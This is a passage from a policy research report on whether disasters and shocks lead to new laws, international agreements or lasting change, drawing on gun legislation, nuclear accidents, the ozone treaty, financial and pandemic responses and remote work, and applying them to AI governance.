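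Cities that suffered more disasters took fewer actions against other types of disaster. If AI policy works the same way, a small AI accident may not prompt preparation for larger and different ones. A hacking incident, for example, would bring rules about hacking and might even reduce work on other dangers.

People can also learn from disasters without new rules. Gandhi, Kahn and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Flood Risk*, found that cities with more past exposure to floods suffered less from later ones. In rich countries, dams, infrastructure and migration all helped. Families can leave a flood plain without waiting for legislation, so counts of policy changes miss this kind of adjustment.

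### Gun bills and gun laws after American mass shootings

American gun policy allows a clearer test, because states make most gun law and mass shootings occur in them more or less at random. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that legislators introduced about 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state.

The 2019 working paper gives the same figure and more detail. Luca and colleagues collected 20,409 bills and 3,199 enacted laws from 1990 to 2014. They compared changes in legislation in states that had a mass shooting with changes over the same period in states that did not, a comparison that histories of famous laws lack. They counted shootings that killed at least four people, excluding gang violence, other crime and most family killings.

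In an average state, the increase was 2.4 bills, and each additional death raised the number of bills by a further 2.3%. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13% of American gun deaths in this period, but on a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. This is a clear case of the disproportionate attention that Jones and Baumgartner describe.

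Enacted laws followed a different pattern from bills. In the year after a mass shooting, Republican-controlled legislatures passed 115% more laws loosening gun restrictions. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in the laws enacted by Democratic legislatures, and no significant overall rise in laws tightening restrictions. After the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, for example, Florida passed a law in 2019 that allowed teachers to carry guns. Supporters argued that armed staff could stop an attacker.

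Stricter laws may still follow mass shootings, even though the study found no significant rise. Its estimates for these laws were imprecise, partly because the people hired to classify the laws often disagreed, which left only 37% of them usable for this question. Stricter laws did become more common under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that finding rests on only 11 cases. The method also cannot detect a nationwide response or laws that take longer than about a year to pass.

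Texas stopped requiring a licence to carry a handgun in 2021, two years after a mass shooting in El Paso. According to Poliquin, student protests after the Parkland shooting led several states to pass new gun control laws. Congress did not act then, but it passed a significant gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Gun control groups are also better organised than they were during the years of the study. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that they could now promote specific policies each time the issue made news, so the pattern from 1990 to 2014 may not last.

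Attention rises more reliably than legislation. Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023) found that, in the words of their title, "public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy." But using surveys from 1987 to 2018, Frey and Kirk found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions* that mass shootings generally increased support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats. School shootings also increased support among Republicans.

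In *Sticking to One's Guns* (2021), Yousaf estimates that a mass shooting also lowers the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happens. Voters near a shooting moved away from the party that favours looser gun laws, while state legislatures under that party loosened them. Shootings put guns on the agenda, but the party in power decided how to respond. Someone who predicted stricter laws in those states from the public reaction alone would have been wrong about the direction of the change.

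### Why some disasters change the law

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and concluded that each type of disaster produces its own kind of politics. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill law. The damage was highly visible and caused public outrage, and Congress could build on its years of debate. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were harder to see and the two sides in the nuclear debate were already far apart.

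With natural disasters, there is often nobody to blame and no organised public demanding prevention. Engineers and seismologists did press for stronger buildings between earthquakes. Hurricane policy had much less advocacy of this kind, and its politics centred on relief for the places that had been hit.

Hurka studied a single type of event, which leaves fewer possible explanations open than comparing four types of disaster in one country. The study covered 17 rampage shootings in Western Europe between 1990 and 2010. In each case the gunman killed at least two people in a public place with a legally acquired weapon, so critics could plausibly blame the gun laws. Twelve of the shootings led to a political debate about gun control, and six of those led to a change in the law within a year. Only one, the 1996 massacre at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland, led to a broad ban.

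Shootings reached the political agenda in two ways. Some killed many people and drew heavy media coverage, which left politicians little choice but to address them. Others reached it only if there was a party already known for supporting gun control, usually a green party, and no election was near. Close to an election, politicians seem to have feared that voters would accuse them of exploiting a tragedy.

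The twelve debates then went as follows:

| Shooting | Unity of reform's opponents | Public pressure | Change in law within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunblane, Britain (1996) | Low | Very high | Handgun ban |
| Mauterndorf, Austria (1997) | High | Rather high | None |
| Bad Reichenhall, Germany (1999) | No organised opposition | Low | None |
| Zug, Switzerland (2001) | High | Low | None |
| Nanterre, France (2002) | No organised opposition | Low | Mental health checks |
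| Erfurt, Germany (2002) | Low | Rather low | Stricter age limits, ban on some shotguns |
| Antwerp, Belgium (2006) | No organised opposition | Rather low | Licences for all firearms, waiting period |
| Jokela, Finland (2007) | Low | Low | None |
| Kauhajoki, Finland (2008) | Low | Rather high | Stricter age limits, mental health checks |
| Winnenden, Germany (2009) | Low | Rather high | More police powers to check gun storage |
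| Cumbria, Britain (2010) | High | Low | None |
| Lörrach, Germany (2010) | High | Low | None |

Hurka concludes that sustained public pressure best explains whether the law changed, but the table gives stronger support to the unity of reform's opponents. The law changed in none of the four cases where opponents stayed united, and in six of the eight where they split or never organised. By comparison, it changed in three of the four cases with fairly high public pressure and in three of the eight with little. Pressure may matter partly because it breaks up the opposition, as it did in Britain after Dunblane, where early concessions from Conservatives only encouraged campaigners to ask for more.

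The number of cases is small. Hurka also rated the conditions from case histories whose endings were already known, so politicians who had accepted a reform were bound to look like part of a divided opposition. Even so, some explanations that sound obvious did poorly. It made little difference whether people blamed only the gun laws or also blamed violent video games, mental illness or school security. The number of deaths was also a poor guide to the outcome. Swiss gun law stayed the same after a gunman killed 14 people in a regional parliament in Zug, while the Belgian parliament overhauled a 1933 law within about a week of a shooting that killed two people in Antwerp.

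Belgium could act that fast because its government had been trying to reform the old law for years and had a proposal ready. The gunman had bought a hunting rifle over the counter with only an identity card, which made the gap in the law obvious. The far-right party Vlaams Belang was a likely opponent of reform, but it stayed quiet because the gunman's family had links to it. Only two members of parliament voted against the new law. A ready proposal did not guarantee reform, however. Swiss politicians had been debating gun control for years before the Zug shooting, but the opponents stayed united and no public campaign formed.

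National institutions affected how far a reform went more than whether one happened. Britain, where a government with a parliamentary majority has unusual freedom to act, passed the only broad ban. Countries whose governments need wider agreement mostly adopted only checks on gun owners and storage rules. But Britain changed nothing under the same system after the Cumbria shootings 14 years later, when Prime Minister David Cameron rejected calls for new restrictions and his party stayed united.

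The one-year limit hides some of the effect of earlier shootings. Germany changed no law in the year after the Bad Reichenhall shooting, but the shooting started a reform effort that was still under way when a gunman attacked a school in Erfurt three years later. In Finland, the debate after the Jokela school shooting was in danger of stalling when a second school shooting, in Kauhajoki, revived it less than a year later. The table counts both reforms only under the second shooting. The first shootings added pressure without producing a law of their own, as the friction hypothesis would predict. So an AI incident that leads to no new rule within a year could still make the next incident more likely to produce one.

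## When do shocks lead to international agreements?

An international agreement binds only the governments that consent to it, whereas a parliament can pass a law over the objections of a minority. If a important enough power stays out, the agreement achieves little. Treaties, often called conventions or protocols, are legally binding on the states that ratify them. Other agreements, such as plans, declarations and standards, are voluntary. Disasters have led to both kinds, but the worst disasters have not always led to the strongest agreements.

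### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power allows the closest comparison, because three accidents involved the same technology and the same international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning, and in December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and compares their performance to put pressure on badly run ones. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules but didn't negotiate a treaty, since the accident had harmed nobody abroad and the United States could correct its own failings. The IAEA did extend its voluntary work. In 1982 it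 began sending safety review teams to countries that asked for them, and in 1984 and 1985 it published guidelines on helping other countries in a nuclear emergency and warning them of radioactive releases that might cross a border.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. No treaty had obliged it to warn its neighbours. On 26 September, five months after the accident, the IAEA's members adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance.

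That speed makes Chernobyl the best case for the shock hypothesis in international law. Governments spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though it is a far bigger text. But the negotiators after Chernobyl could start from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so they also had a forum that both Cold War blocs accepted. And the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had begun a policy of openness, which made it easier for the Soviet government to cooperate.

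The two conventions adopted within months of Chernobyl were also narrow. They cover how governments respond after an accident, and set no safety standards for reactors. Governments took eight years to adopt a convention on preventing accidents, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on penalties. Nuclear operators moved faster on prevention. In 1989 they founded a worldwide association modelled on INPO, so Three Mile Island had an international effect a decade later.

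In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents rated level 7, the top of the official severity scale. Yet the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to require safety upgrades at existing plants. Governments could not reach consensus on the amendment, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

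The shock hypothesis predicts that worse shocks bring bigger changes, but Chernobyl and Fukushima led to different responses despite having the same official rating, Level 7. The scale is crude, however. Level 7 has no upper limit, Chernobyl released much more radioactive material, and most of Fukushima's fallout drifted over the Pacific instead of over other countries. Fukushima also exposed no gap as obvious as the Soviet silence about Chernobyl, because the notification and assistance treaties already existed. Counting new treaties therefore makes the response to Fukushima look like a failure, partly because the response to Chernobyl had already filled that gap.

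### The ozone layer

Most of the work behind the ozone treaty came before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, though people often describe the treaty as a quick response to it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The chemical industry fought regulation for about ten years, though the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Meanwhile the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought governments together to negotiate. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs.

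British scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months later, in May 1985. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The ozone hole alarmed the public and probably helped, but it had a smaller role in the talks than most accounts give it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that it had little influence on the negotiations because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. The decisive measurements came from research flights over Antarctica that were still under way when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The hole may have mattered more in 1990, when governments knew its cause and agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Countries have now phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances relative to 1990 levels.

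Industry had also changed sides. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The prospect of a treaty therefore gave companies a reason to finish developing substitutes. Secretary of State George Shultz and UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, acted as policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense. Shultz won support for a strong agreement inside a US administration that disliked regulation, and Tolba brokered the compromises between governments.

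### Banks, ransomware and a pandemic

Rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. The paper supports this with three cases from outside the nuclear and environmental fields.

Their example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, when all the major economies faced bank failures and frozen credit at the same time. Governments could already coordinate through central banks, finance ministries and a Financial Stability Forum. In 2009 they turned the forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. By the end of 2010 they had also agreed on Basel III, the third version of standards that dated from 1988. It requires banks to hold more capital against losses.

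Neither the board's decisions nor the Basel standards are legally binding, but most major financial centres wrote Basel III into their own law. The reforms also included a trigger rule, which is fixed in advance and requires a set action when a measured threshold is crossed. Regulators score each large bank on its importance to the financial system, and a bank above the threshold must hold extra capital, so nobody has to win a new political argument each time a bank grows too large. The crisis also hurt poorer countries, but they had little say in the reforms, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that an AI crisis could leave them in the same position.

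The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to very little international change, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyber emergencies.

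They do credit WannaCry with clarifying that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits to state hackers. But a UN expert group had already agreed in 2015 on a norm against damaging critical infrastructure. If the attack strengthened that norm, it did so slowly, since the group's successor failed to agree on a report in June 2017, a month after the attack.

The World Health Organization (WHO) already had binding International Health Regulations when COVID-19 appeared. Governments had begun revising them in 1995, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 helped them finish in 2005. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to many calls for better coordination but no new treaty. COVID-19 was far worse, with more than seven million officially reported deaths. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. The pandemic is the largest recent test of whether shared harm produces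 agreement, though it is less useful as a test of sudden shocks, for the reasons DeLeo and colleagues give.

WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. According to the WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the organisation declared an emergency. The United States left the negotiations and is not taking part.

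The agreement still has no practical effect because governments postponed the hardest question, which is how to share dangerous pathogens and the medical products that companies develop from them. Countries cannot implement the agreement until they finish an annex on this (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). African governments want both kinds of sharing to carry equal weight, so that a country that hands over virus samples can count on receiving vaccines. Under their proposal, samples and data would stay in national or regional hands, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access.

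Urgency has since faded. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush after the September 2026 round. Negotiators now hope to put the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

### Treaties without a disaster

Governments also sign treaties when nothing has gone wrong. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent and sets aside territorial claims. It grew out of a year and a half of joint scientific research there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. Its main principles came from a 1963 UN General Assembly declaration.

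The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty were both signed in tense periods. Sputnik had frightened Americans in 1957, and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war in 1962. But no accident in Antarctica or in orbit forced anyone to act. The treaties also show that bitter rivals can agree on limits in advance. It helped that the rivals gave up little, since missiles on the ground were more useful to both sides than bombs in orbit.

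### Testing the explanations

Five conditions might explain why some shocks led to agreements and others did not: an institution able to bring rivals together and draft a text, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests favour a deal, and a solution that is ready to use. The seven shocks compare as follows:

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Result |
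|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No agreement |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not yet proved | Expected | Yes | Partly | Treaty in 28 months |
| Financial crisis | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Non-binding but widely adopted standards in about two years |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan in six months |
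| WannaCry | No | Only later | Yes | No | Partly | No agreement |
| COVID-19 | Yes, but weak | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty adopted after five years, not yet in force |

An institution was in place for six of the seven events, including some that led to little. This fits the idea that an institution is necessary but not sufficient, though WannaCry is the only case without one. Clear evidence of the cause looks less important than people assume. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had that evidence, and the cause of the Fukushima accident was never in doubt.

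Aligned interests are the only condition that separates Chernobyl, the ozone hole and the financial crisis from the other four shocks. This is also the condition closest to being circular. If researchers infer that governments' interests were aligned from the fact that the governments signed, alignment will seem to explain every treaty. They would need evidence from before the signing, such as DuPont's announcement in 1986.

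Wilkinson and colleagues propose four factors instead. Leaders have to frame the event as a shared crisis. Someone needs enough authority to get past the usual vetoes, and others must accept that authority as legitimate. Procedures for turning decisions into action must already exist, and the main players' incentives must stay aligned long enough for a reform to last. The last two factors overlap with the five conditions, while framing and authority are new.

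However, the factors change during the chapter. When the paper explains why the response to the financial crisis succeeded, it lists equal harm, existing institutions, a shared understanding of the cause and concentrated authority. When it describes the future events most likely to bring lasting rules, it adds trusted technical experts and drops concentrated authority. Only existing institutions appear in all three lists. The paper also suggests that a crisis hitting every major power equally offers the best prospects for comprehensive rules, but that a narrow technical crisis is easier to coordinate on. Both could be true, but together they leave few crises where the theory would predict no agreement.

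The shortage of cases makes this hard to fix. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and there are only seven events, so many different rules would fit them equally well. Anyone rating the conditions also already knows how each case ended, a weakness shared by Hurka's study of shootings. The comparisons also rely on famous cases. They seldom include the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, and governments adopted a global convention on major industrial accidents only in 1993. The comparisons also leave out quiet periods. The UN Secretary-General is the official keeper of more than 560 multilateral treaties, and a fair test would have to count how many of them followed a disaster.

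Even the ranking of successes depends on the measure. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the financial crisis as the model to follow and COVID-19 as the failure to avoid. But COVID-19 led to a treaty and a set of amended health regulations, both binding under international law, while the financial crisis led to no binding law. The banking standards that followed the financial crisis have nonetheless changed behavior far more.

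Earlier drafts are firmer evidence, because historians can date them. The Chernobyl conventions drew on existing guidelines, the Montreal Protocol on the Vienna Convention, Basel III on two earlier versions, and the Outer Space Treaty on the 1963 declaration. The pandemic negotiators had an agreed text from 2011 on sharing viruses and vaccines, but it covered only influenza, and they are still arguing about other pathogens. The institution hypothesis predicts this pattern. But a draft isn't enough by itself, since governments turned down the Swiss amendment after Fukushima even though it was ready.

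### Which conditions does AI meet?

AI harm could easily cross borders, because people in many countries use the same few models and malicious software spreads internationally, as WannaCry did. But it might not hurt the major powers equally. If an AI failure crippled American banks but spared Chinese ones, the Chinese government could see it as an advantage, while the US government could regard it as an attack.

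The cause of an AI incident would often be disputed. If an AI agent shut down part of a power grid, investigators would have to work out whether to blame the model's behaviour, the company that deployed it or a person who misused it. As Wilkinson and colleagues point out, private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. By contrast, any country with a detector could measure fallout from Chernobyl.

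AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and several countries have AI safety institutes that test models and work together. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that no international body yet looks well suited to manage a global AI crisis.

Political alignment is the hardest condition to judge, because relations between the United States and China have shifted during 2026. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues described a deadlock in which the United States saw no reason to let a treaty constrain its AI industry and China could not accept outside inspection of its models. In September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Some people have compared this channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was set up in 1963, eight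 months after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China, however, acted before any AI emergency on that scale. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1986 notification convention is more precise, since it applies when a radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety.

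Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist rules that stifled AI development, according to IANS (*Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

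Trump and Xi did agree on one point. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the ban on bombs in orbit, the new agreement rules out little that either side wanted to do. Bessent also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. That week, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China.

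How ready a solution is depends on the kind of agreement. Governments could adapt the 1986 notification convention to AI fairly quickly if they settled on a definition of a reportable incident, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting such texts in advance. A treaty limiting how powerful AI systems may become would be much harder to write because each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that could require the access to models that China has refused.

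## Why did remote work outlast the pandemic?

Remote work is the best evidence that a shock can cause lasting adoption. In 2017 and 2018 Americans worked from home on about 5% of full workdays. The share reached 61% in May 2020, when stay-at-home orders covered most of the country. In July 2026 it was still about 26%, more than three years after the US government ended the public health emergency.

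The 2020 and 2026 figures come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey that the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis have run since May 2020. Working from home was already growing before the pandemic, so the fair comparison is with that earlier trend. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, calculate that the permanent increase equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate. Elsewhere, Barrero and colleagues put the 2025 level at 3.5 times that of 2019, which implies a share of about 7% in 2019 and earlier growth of roughly half a point a year. At that rate, the share would have reached 10% or 11% by 2026, about 15 points below the actual figure. Even at twice that rate, it would have reached only 14%.

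The survey leaves out very low earners and people who never go online. Its monthly readings also vary, from 24.5% in January 2026 to 26.9% in March, so small changes mean little. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap from the old trend.

Barrero, Bloom and Davis also predicted the outcome, which is rare in research on shocks. In April 2021, *Why Working from Home Will Stick* used employers' plans to forecast that Americans would do just over 20% of full workdays at home after the pandemic. The actual share was slightly higher.

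### The technology already existed

Broadband, video calls and cloud software were in ordinary use before 2020. Skype had offered video calls since the mid-2000s, and Zoom had been on sale since 2013. Yet the share of people working at home three or more days a week rose only from 0.75% in 1980 to 2.4% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2018, even as personal computers and the internet spread through offices. Cheaper technology did have some effect. Barrero and colleagues cite a study of 14 European countries that found home working grew more where the price of computing and communications equipment fell faster.

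Differences between Australian regions help test whether people kept working from home because remote-work software improved after the pandemic began, as the capability hypothesis might suggest. After a national lockdown in early 2020, local outbreaks led to long further lockdowns in Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), while the rest of the country had only short ones. Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025), in *A new equilibrium*, followed more than 10,000 office workers between 2002 and 2023. Home working was nearly identical in the two groups of regions up to 2019, but a gap then opened between them. Better software cannot explain this gap, because workers in both groups could use the same software.

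| Region | Extra days in lockdown | Extra share of hours worked at home, 2020–21 | Extra share, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 46 | 11.2 points | No lasting effect |
| New South Wales | 90 | 24.1 points | 8.9 points |
| Victoria | 206 | 34.9 points | 12.3 points |

Home working remained more common where lockdowns had been longer, as the shock hypothesis predicts. The ACT result suggests that a short disruption may have no lasting effect, though the ACT is one small territory and the threshold could be different elsewhere. The gap between the regions also began to narrow in 2022, so some of the effect may since have disappeared.

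Part-time home working persisted much more than fully remote work. About 49% of the lockdowns' effect on whether people did any work at home remained in 2022–23, compared with 11% of the effect on working entirely from home.

### Learning by being forced to try

Barrero and colleagues think the pandemic mattered mainly because it made people try remote work, which they had wrongly avoided. Nearly six in ten Americans who worked from home said they were more productive there than they had expected, and only 14% said they were less productive. On average, respondents rated their productivity at home 7.1% higher than they had expected.

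Such surprises can make a change last in two ways. Even if people's expectations are right on average, some will find that working from home suits them unusually well and will keep doing it. If expectations are too pessimistic on average, many more will keep working from home. The survey answers suggest that both effects occurred. Employers also planned 1.5 more days a week at home for people who reported the best surprises than for those who reported the worst. However, workers were recalling their own expectations and rating their own output, and those who enjoyed being at home had a reason to rate it highly.

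A London Underground strike provides evidence that does not depend on people's opinions. Staff walked out for 48 hours in February 2014, closing 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike. The old routes were all available again on the third day, so anyone who kept using a new route had presumably found it better.

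Larcom and colleagues studied 6,946 commuters who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Commuters who had to change their journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to use a different route afterwards than those who had not changed. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances most, which suggests that commuters had been relying on poor information to choose their routes.

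The 5.4-point figure is probably too high, because people who changed route during the strike may simply have been more flexible. Comparing commuters by whether their usual station had closed avoids this problem and gives 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues think 2.6 is too low, because it ignores people who changed trains at a closed station. The records also stop about a week after the strike, so they can't show whether the new habits lasted for months.

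Two days were enough to change some commuters' habits, but 46 extra days of lockdown had no lasting effect on office work in the ACT. The difference makes sense because a commuter can try a new route alone and for free, while an office has to buy equipment and reorganise its work.

### How a shock can overcome a switching cost

Suppose a firm earns $1,000,000 a year with its staff in the office and would earn $1,020,000 with most of them at home. Switching has a one-time cost of $150,000 for laptops, security software and training. If the firm plans five years ahead, the switch would bring in an extra 5 × $20,000 = $100,000, which is less than it costs, so the firm sensibly stays in the office.

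A pandemic cuts what the firm can earn in the office to $400,000 a year. If the closure lasts a year, the firm gains $620,000 that year by sending people home, so it pays the $150,000. When the office reopens, returning would not recover that money, so the firm compares only yearly earnings. It stays remote because it earns $1,020,000 a year that way, compared with $1,000,000 in the office.

More generally, let R be yearly earnings with remote work, O yearly earnings in the office, T the number of years the firm plans ahead, and C the switching cost. In normal times the firm switches only if (R − O) × T is greater than C. Once it has paid C, it stays remote as long as R is greater than O. A shock therefore makes a permanent difference only when

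0 < (R − O) × T < C

A shock can lead to lasting use of a technology only if the technology is already good enough to keep using. A firm will return to the office as soon as it can if remote work is worse, and it would have switched without a shock if remote work were much better.

The length of the closure matters too. If the firm knew that the office would close for only two weeks, switching would be worth about $123,000 over the five years, and the firm would wait for the office to reopen. With these numbers, the firm would switch only if it expected the closure to last more than about a month.

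Firms can also be wrong about R. A manager who believed remote work would bring in only $970,000 would refuse to switch even if switching cost nothing, and would never find out the truth unless forced to try it.

By January 2021, the average American who worked from home had spent 15 hours preparing to do so, and they and their employer had together spent $561. If the hours are valued at workers' wages, the national total was 0.7% of a year's GDP. Businesses also spent more on computers and software in 2020 while their other investment fell. But most laptops bought in 2020 would have needed replacing by 2026, so equipment alone cannot explain why people still work from home.

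### Coordination, stigma and new inventions

A firm's earnings from remote work also depend on what other firms do. A law firm may lose business by going remote if its clients expect to meet in person, but not if they are working from home too. Barrero and colleagues argue in *Evolution of Work From Home* (2023) that because suppliers, producers and customers all experimented at the same time, they learned things they could hardly have learned separately.

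Many employers had also seen working from home as a way to avoid work. Two-thirds of respondents said opinions of working from home had improved among people they knew since the pandemic began, and fewer than 7% said opinions had worsened. This improvement made it safer for ambitious employees to ask for days at home.

The shock also changed what inventors worked on. Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova searched the text of US patent applications from 2010 onwards for technologies that support remote work, such as video conferencing. The share of new applications in this category more than doubled between January and September 2020, rising far above its previous peak. So a shock can cause capability gains, which makes the shock and capability hypotheses harder to tell apart over periods of several years.

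However, a patent application is not a working product, and some inventors may have described existing projects in newly fashionable terms. If better tools were steadily making remote work more attractive, the share of days worked at home should also have kept rising. Fortune (2023) quoted Barrero and colleagues as expecting "a longer-run growth acceleration" on top of the initial jump, but the share has not grown since.

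Barrero and colleagues originally also expected remote work to last because people would stay wary of crowds. Only 28% of respondents expected to return fully to their old activities once vaccines were available. That fear has presumably faded by now, but remote work has persisted.

In later work, Barrero and colleagues estimate that experimentation accounts for over 90% of the rise in home working since 2019. This figure comes from an economic model, and other models lead to different explanations. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2020), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences*, conclude from their simulations that the pandemic made home working more productive relative to the office. Both accounts treat the pandemic as the cause, but in the first, firms had misjudged remote work before 2020, while in the second they may have judged it correctly until conditions changed.

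### Is remote work productive enough to explain this?

The evidence on productivity is mixed. Barrero and colleagues cite a randomised trial in a Chinese call centre in which home working raised output by 13%, mostly because people took fewer breaks. They also cite a study in which elite chess players performed worse when competing from home. At an American company's call centres, remote workers answered 11% fewer calls per hour than on-site workers before the pandemic, according to *Working Remotely*, by Natalia Emanuel and Emma Harrington. Barrero and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that study, the same employee was about 8% more productive at home, but less productive people were more likely to choose remote jobs. The company's managers could therefore have been right to hesitate about offering such jobs, even though working from home did not itself reduce productivity.

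More recent research distinguishes fully remote work from hybrid work, in which people split the week between home and office. Barrero and colleagues found in 2023 that fully remote work is associated with about 10% lower productivity than office work. AEI's *What We're Learning About Work-from-Home and Productivity Growth* attributes this partly to poorer communication. Well-organised hybrid work appears to make no difference to productivity, but helps firms recruit and keep staff.

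Hybrid work can last without raising output because workers value it. On average, they would give up about 7% of their pay for the option of working from home two or three days a week, and employers can offer this without losing output. Fully remote work is harder to justify because savings on office space and hiring have to make up for lost productivity. This fits what survived in Australia and the United States. In the year to August 2026, 26% of full-time American employees were hybrid, 12% were fully remote, and 62% worked entirely on site.

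Larger claims about productivity depend on whether commuting counts as working time. Barrero and colleagues, who count it, estimate that returning to pre-pandemic working arrangements would lower output per hour by 3.5%. In 2021 they projected a gain of 4.6% on a similar basis, but only 1.0% by the usual measure.

### Orders to return to the office

Some large employers have tried to reverse the change. Amazon told its office staff to come in five days a week from January 2025, and the US government ordered its employees back the same month. These orders have had little effect on the national figures. Flex Index's *Mandates vs Reality* reports, from official data, that 34.9% of American workers did at least some work at home in 2025, up from 33.4% in 2024. Treasury & Risk's *Most workers prefer remote jobs* (2026) describes a February 2026 FlexJobs survey in which 76% of workers said their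 employer had not raised its attendance requirements. FlexJobs is a site that advertises remote jobs, so its respondents may not be typical.

Remote work still shows signs of a slow decline. In data from Barrero and colleagues, home working has fallen since 2023 at every level of education, although they describe it as having stabilised since about then. Among people with a four-year degree, the share of workdays at home fell from 34.8% in 2023 to 30.8% in the first months of 2026. In Canada, the share of workers who do most of their hours at home fell for a fourth year running, to 17.4% in May 2025, according to HRD's *How many workers are still working from home?*. The Canadian figure excludes hybrid workers who spend most of the week in the office, so it may exaggerate the decline.

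### Telehealth and temporary rules

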